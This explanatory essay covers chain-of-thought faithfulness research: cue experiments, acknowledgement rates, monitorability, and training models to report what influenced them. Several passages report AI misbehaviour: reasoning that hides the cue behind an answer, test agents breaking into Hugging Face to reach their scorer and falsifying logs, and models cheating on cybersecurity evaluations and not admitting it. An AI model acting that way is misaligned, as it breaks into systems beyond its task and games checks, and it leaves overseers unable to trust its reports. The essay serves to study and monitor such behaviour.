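MYCIN's explanations were translations of the rules it had just used. A language model writes an explanation of its answer one token at a time, like all its other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation gives the real reasons. To measure how often it doesn't, researchers need to know the cause of an answer in advance, so they introduce one themselves.

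### A question with and without a cue

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask the same question with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model answered B the first time and C the second, the cue has probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the cue. The result is a rate:

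$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers where the reasoning acknowledges the cue}}{\text{answers that the cue changed}}$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with and without the cue, and switches to the answer the cue suggests on 40 of them. Its reasoning acknowledges the cue in 10 of those 40 cases, so the rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because there was no influence to acknowledge.

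The rate can be too low for a model that was guessing. If the model would have changed its answer on eight of the 40 questions even without the cue, just from being asked twice, it was right not to mention the cue in those cases, and the true rate is 10 out of 32, or 31%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features swayed the models' answers, but there was no mention of them in the models' reasoning.

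Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of cue to test two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned the cues that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the cue were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In another part of the study, training with rewards made models use the cues more, but their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

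### What counts as acknowledging a cue

Young repeated the test on 12 models that their developers released for anyone to run, using 498 questions and his own versions of the six cues. The overall rate was much higher, at 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model. Larger models were not clearly better.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his test accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Readers can learn little about a model from a single percentage unless they also know the cue and the scoring method.

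Young's data show how much the scoring method matters. He scored every case twice. The first method searched the reasoning for words that pointed to the cue, such as "professor", and sent cases without them to a panel of three language models. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue to reach its answer.

| Cue | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by word search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
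|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

(The sixth cue, which always put the wrong answer first in the list, changed few answers and left no text to mention.)

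The gap for the professor is probably due to reasoning that mentions the professor's opinion but describes the model's matching answer as independent. The mention helps readers look for possible influences, but the description is false if the model would have answered differently without the professor's opinion.

Claude Sonnet 4's figure in the last row is surprising if models leave out reasons because those reasons look bad. Using a stolen answer key looks worse than agreeing with a professor, yet the models acknowledged it more often under this scoring method (though not under the other). Young's wording may have contributed, because the answer-key cue explicitly told the model to use the information.

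A model with a high acknowledgment rate can still leave out the real cause of many answers. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% of the cues that changed its answer, far more than Seed-1.6-Flash, but cues changed its answers about twice as often. Each model therefore changed its answer because of a cue without acknowledging it on about 14 of every 100 questions that included one.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. Perhaps the professor's opinion only prompts the model to take answer C seriously, and the arguments it then writes down do lead it to C. Its reasoning would accurately record the steps it took but leave out why it took them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) similarly distinguishes what steps a model took from why it gave its answer. The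 objection limits what the hint experiments can establish about the steps, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know whether the answer would have been the same without the professor's opinion.

### What reaches the user

Most users read the answer and skip the reasoning, if they can see it at all. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the cue in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answers.

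Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that they gave one answer and stopped because the prompt's instruction was to select exactly one.

That explanation doesn't work for the experiment in *Did the Model Use That?*, where Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) told models to end each response by naming any supplied information that the answer depended on. They asked each question once with a user's suggestion and four times without it. When a model gave the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer in at most one of the four tries without it, and as making no difference if the model gave it in at least three. Repeating the question makes it less likely that a chance match with the suggestion will be counted as influence.

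When a suggestion influenced their answers, nine of the 11 leading models tested credited it in only 1–31% of cases. The other two credited suggestions more often, whether or not the suggestions had influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of cases where the suggestion had an influence and 65% of cases where it didn't.

Zhou and colleagues penalised both mistakes by averaging the share of influential suggestions that a model credited and the share of other suggestions that it correctly left out. GPT-5 mini scored $(0.71 + 0.35)/2 = 0.53$, barely better than the 0.50 that a model would get by always crediting the user or never doing so. No leading model scored above 0.66.

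This makes it harder for users to rely on a model appropriately. Suppose a user suggests an answer and the model agrees. The agreement should make the user more confident only if the model would have given that answer without the suggestion. The reply looks the same either way, and on these figures the model's own statement of its reasons barely helps the user tell which happened.

### How the account and the cause come apart

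Developers mostly train models to produce answers that people or grading programs approve of, and an answer can win approval whether or not its stated reasons are the real ones. The same network writes both the answer and the chain of thought, so habits it learns for one can spread to the other. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among several pressures that can make written reasoning less informative. Another is training a model against a program that reads its reasoning and penalises bad intentions, because the model may learn to stop writing the intentions down while continuing the behaviour.

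Much of a model's computation also never becomes text. A model does a lot of arithmetic for each token, and it can sometimes reach an answer in its activations without writing any steps. Britain's AI Security Institute tested this ability with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model could solve only six-minute problems. If a model can solve such long problems without writing, its written reasoning may leave out a lot.

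An explanation that a model writes after its answer also comes too late to have influenced that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and researchers can test whether it matters by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the text had little influence on it. Young reports that when Lanham and colleagues tried this on Claude models, the results varied widely between tasks.

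People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own reasons, which psychologists call confabulation. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often work out why they did something much as an onlooker would, by thinking of a plausible cause. Zhou and colleagues note that a model, too, has to infer what its answer depended on.

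The comparison has limits, since similar mistakes may have different causes. Models are also much easier to check. Researchers can rerun a model without the cue as often as they like, whereas a shopper asked to choose again would remember the first choice.

### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

Written reasoning can be a useful clue even when it is incomplete. It should be most informative on tasks that a model cannot do without writing, because some of the necessary work must then appear in the text. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* warns that monitoring can fail even on these tasks. For example, a model might need to write out a long calculation but not its reason for starting it.

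Investigators had a chance to use such reasoning outside an experiment in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's early account, reported by The Decoder, the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test.

The agents' reasoning suggested a different main motive. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied about 1,300 transcripts that included chains of thought for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They looked closely at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 had written about getting access to the scorer, the program that would grade them, or information about it, and 89 had written about finding solutions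 or other agents' records, so most had both aims. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30.

This makes sense, because many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were confident that no legitimate solution existed. They wanted to learn how to get a passing grade without one. Their actions alone would not have shown this, since an agent searching private files might have been looking for either a legitimate solution or a way to pass without one.

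The reasoning also showed that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few held back for ethical reasons, but most carried on. This is useful for preventing a repeat, because it suggests that explaining the task's limits more clearly would not have been enough.

The agents' reasoning was in one respect a better record than the log of their actions, because they did not seem interested in altering it. Some agents worked on ways to falsify the log, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false log entries, all of which seemed to be small tests. METR is not sure why the agents treated their reasoning differently, but suggests that it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought.

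The figures may be unreliable. The investigators had far too much text to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the motives, and did not have time to check its work carefully. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The agents' stated motives are plausible, but OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so nobody could test them by rerunning it without the scorer to see whether it would still have attacked.

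Finding a motive in a model's reasoning is also stronger evidence than not finding one. The investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, which is mildly reassuring, but the hint experiments showed that a model's reasoning can leave out a real cause.

Asking models afterwards seems to work less well. The AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated in some of them. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, when asked, models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Reading the chain of thought didn't fully solve the problem, because some models had written almost nothing about the step where they cheated. The institute doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

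Written reasoning may also become less useful. The institute's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Training models to report what influenced them

Researchers can use the hint experiment to train models as well as to test them, because it shows what information affected an answer. In Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT, a model answers a question that comes with outside information, such as a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer. The model then writes a last line stating what it relied on. The researchers rerun the question without the information to learn whether it mattered, correct only that last line, and train the model on the result.

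These are the results for one small model, Qwen3-8B, on user suggestions:

| Method | Influential suggestions left out | Other suggestions wrongly credited | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 100% | 1% | 0.49 |
| An instruction to name only what changed the answer | 96% | 3% | 0.51 |
| Training to acknowledge influence in the reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| CREDIT with the correct lines shuffled at random | 78% | 22% | 0.50 |
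| CREDIT | 14% | 14% | 0.86 |

The model in the third row learned to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, where it scored 0.74, but the user saw none of this. The shuffled version is a good control because it taught the model the format of the line without teaching it when to credit the user.

The score of 0.86 makes the result look slightly better than it is, though. Many of the suggestions were wrong, and a model rarely gives a particular wrong answer unless someone has suggested it. A rule that credits the user's suggestion whenever the answer matches it therefore scores between 0.76 and 0.89 without using any information about the model. The harder test uses only answers that match the suggestion, so this rule is useless. On that test, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77, a real improvement that still leaves many mistakes.

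The training also had fairly narrow effects. When Zhou and colleagues trained the model only on user suggestions, its score for crediting tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on all four kinds of information fixed this and helped with some new kinds, but it barely helped with notes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The team tested only models much smaller than the leading ones, on questions with short answers.

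Recognising an influence and reporting it seem to be separate skills. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), models learned from examples to predict what influenced them, with a correlation of more than 0.66 between predicted and actual influence. But they still struggled to mention those influences when explaining their decisions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded better explanations taught them to do both. Zhou and colleagues tried a version of that reward and got no improvement, but they had left out parts of the original method, so their result is only weak evidence against it.

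Models might also learn to recite the right kind of explanation without any connection to what they do. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests for this. Researchers train a model on true statements about how its answers would change if they removed a cue, but the training also changes some of the model's behaviour. For example, the model may start to ignore a hint it used to follow, which makes the statement it learned about that hint false. A model that was only reciting would repeat the old statement, but the paper reports that explanations tend to follow the new behaviour, which no training example had described. Karvonen and colleagues also found that models trained to predict the effects of ordinary prompt edits got better at predicting the effect of removing a hint, although their training had included no hints.

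These results are encouraging, but a model could get better at predicting its own behavior from the question alone, as an onlooker would, without any special access to its workings. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that models have such access. The difference hardly matters to a user as long as the report is right. It matters more to someone investigating a failure like the Hugging Face attack, where an onlooker's guess would add little to what the investigators could work out themselves.

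Zhou and colleagues also warn that the same training data could teach a model to conceal what influenced it, and that users may trust its statements too much. When the stakes are high, they recommend also rerunning the model with each piece of information removed in turn. With four reruns per document, checking an answer based on ten documents would take 40 reruns.
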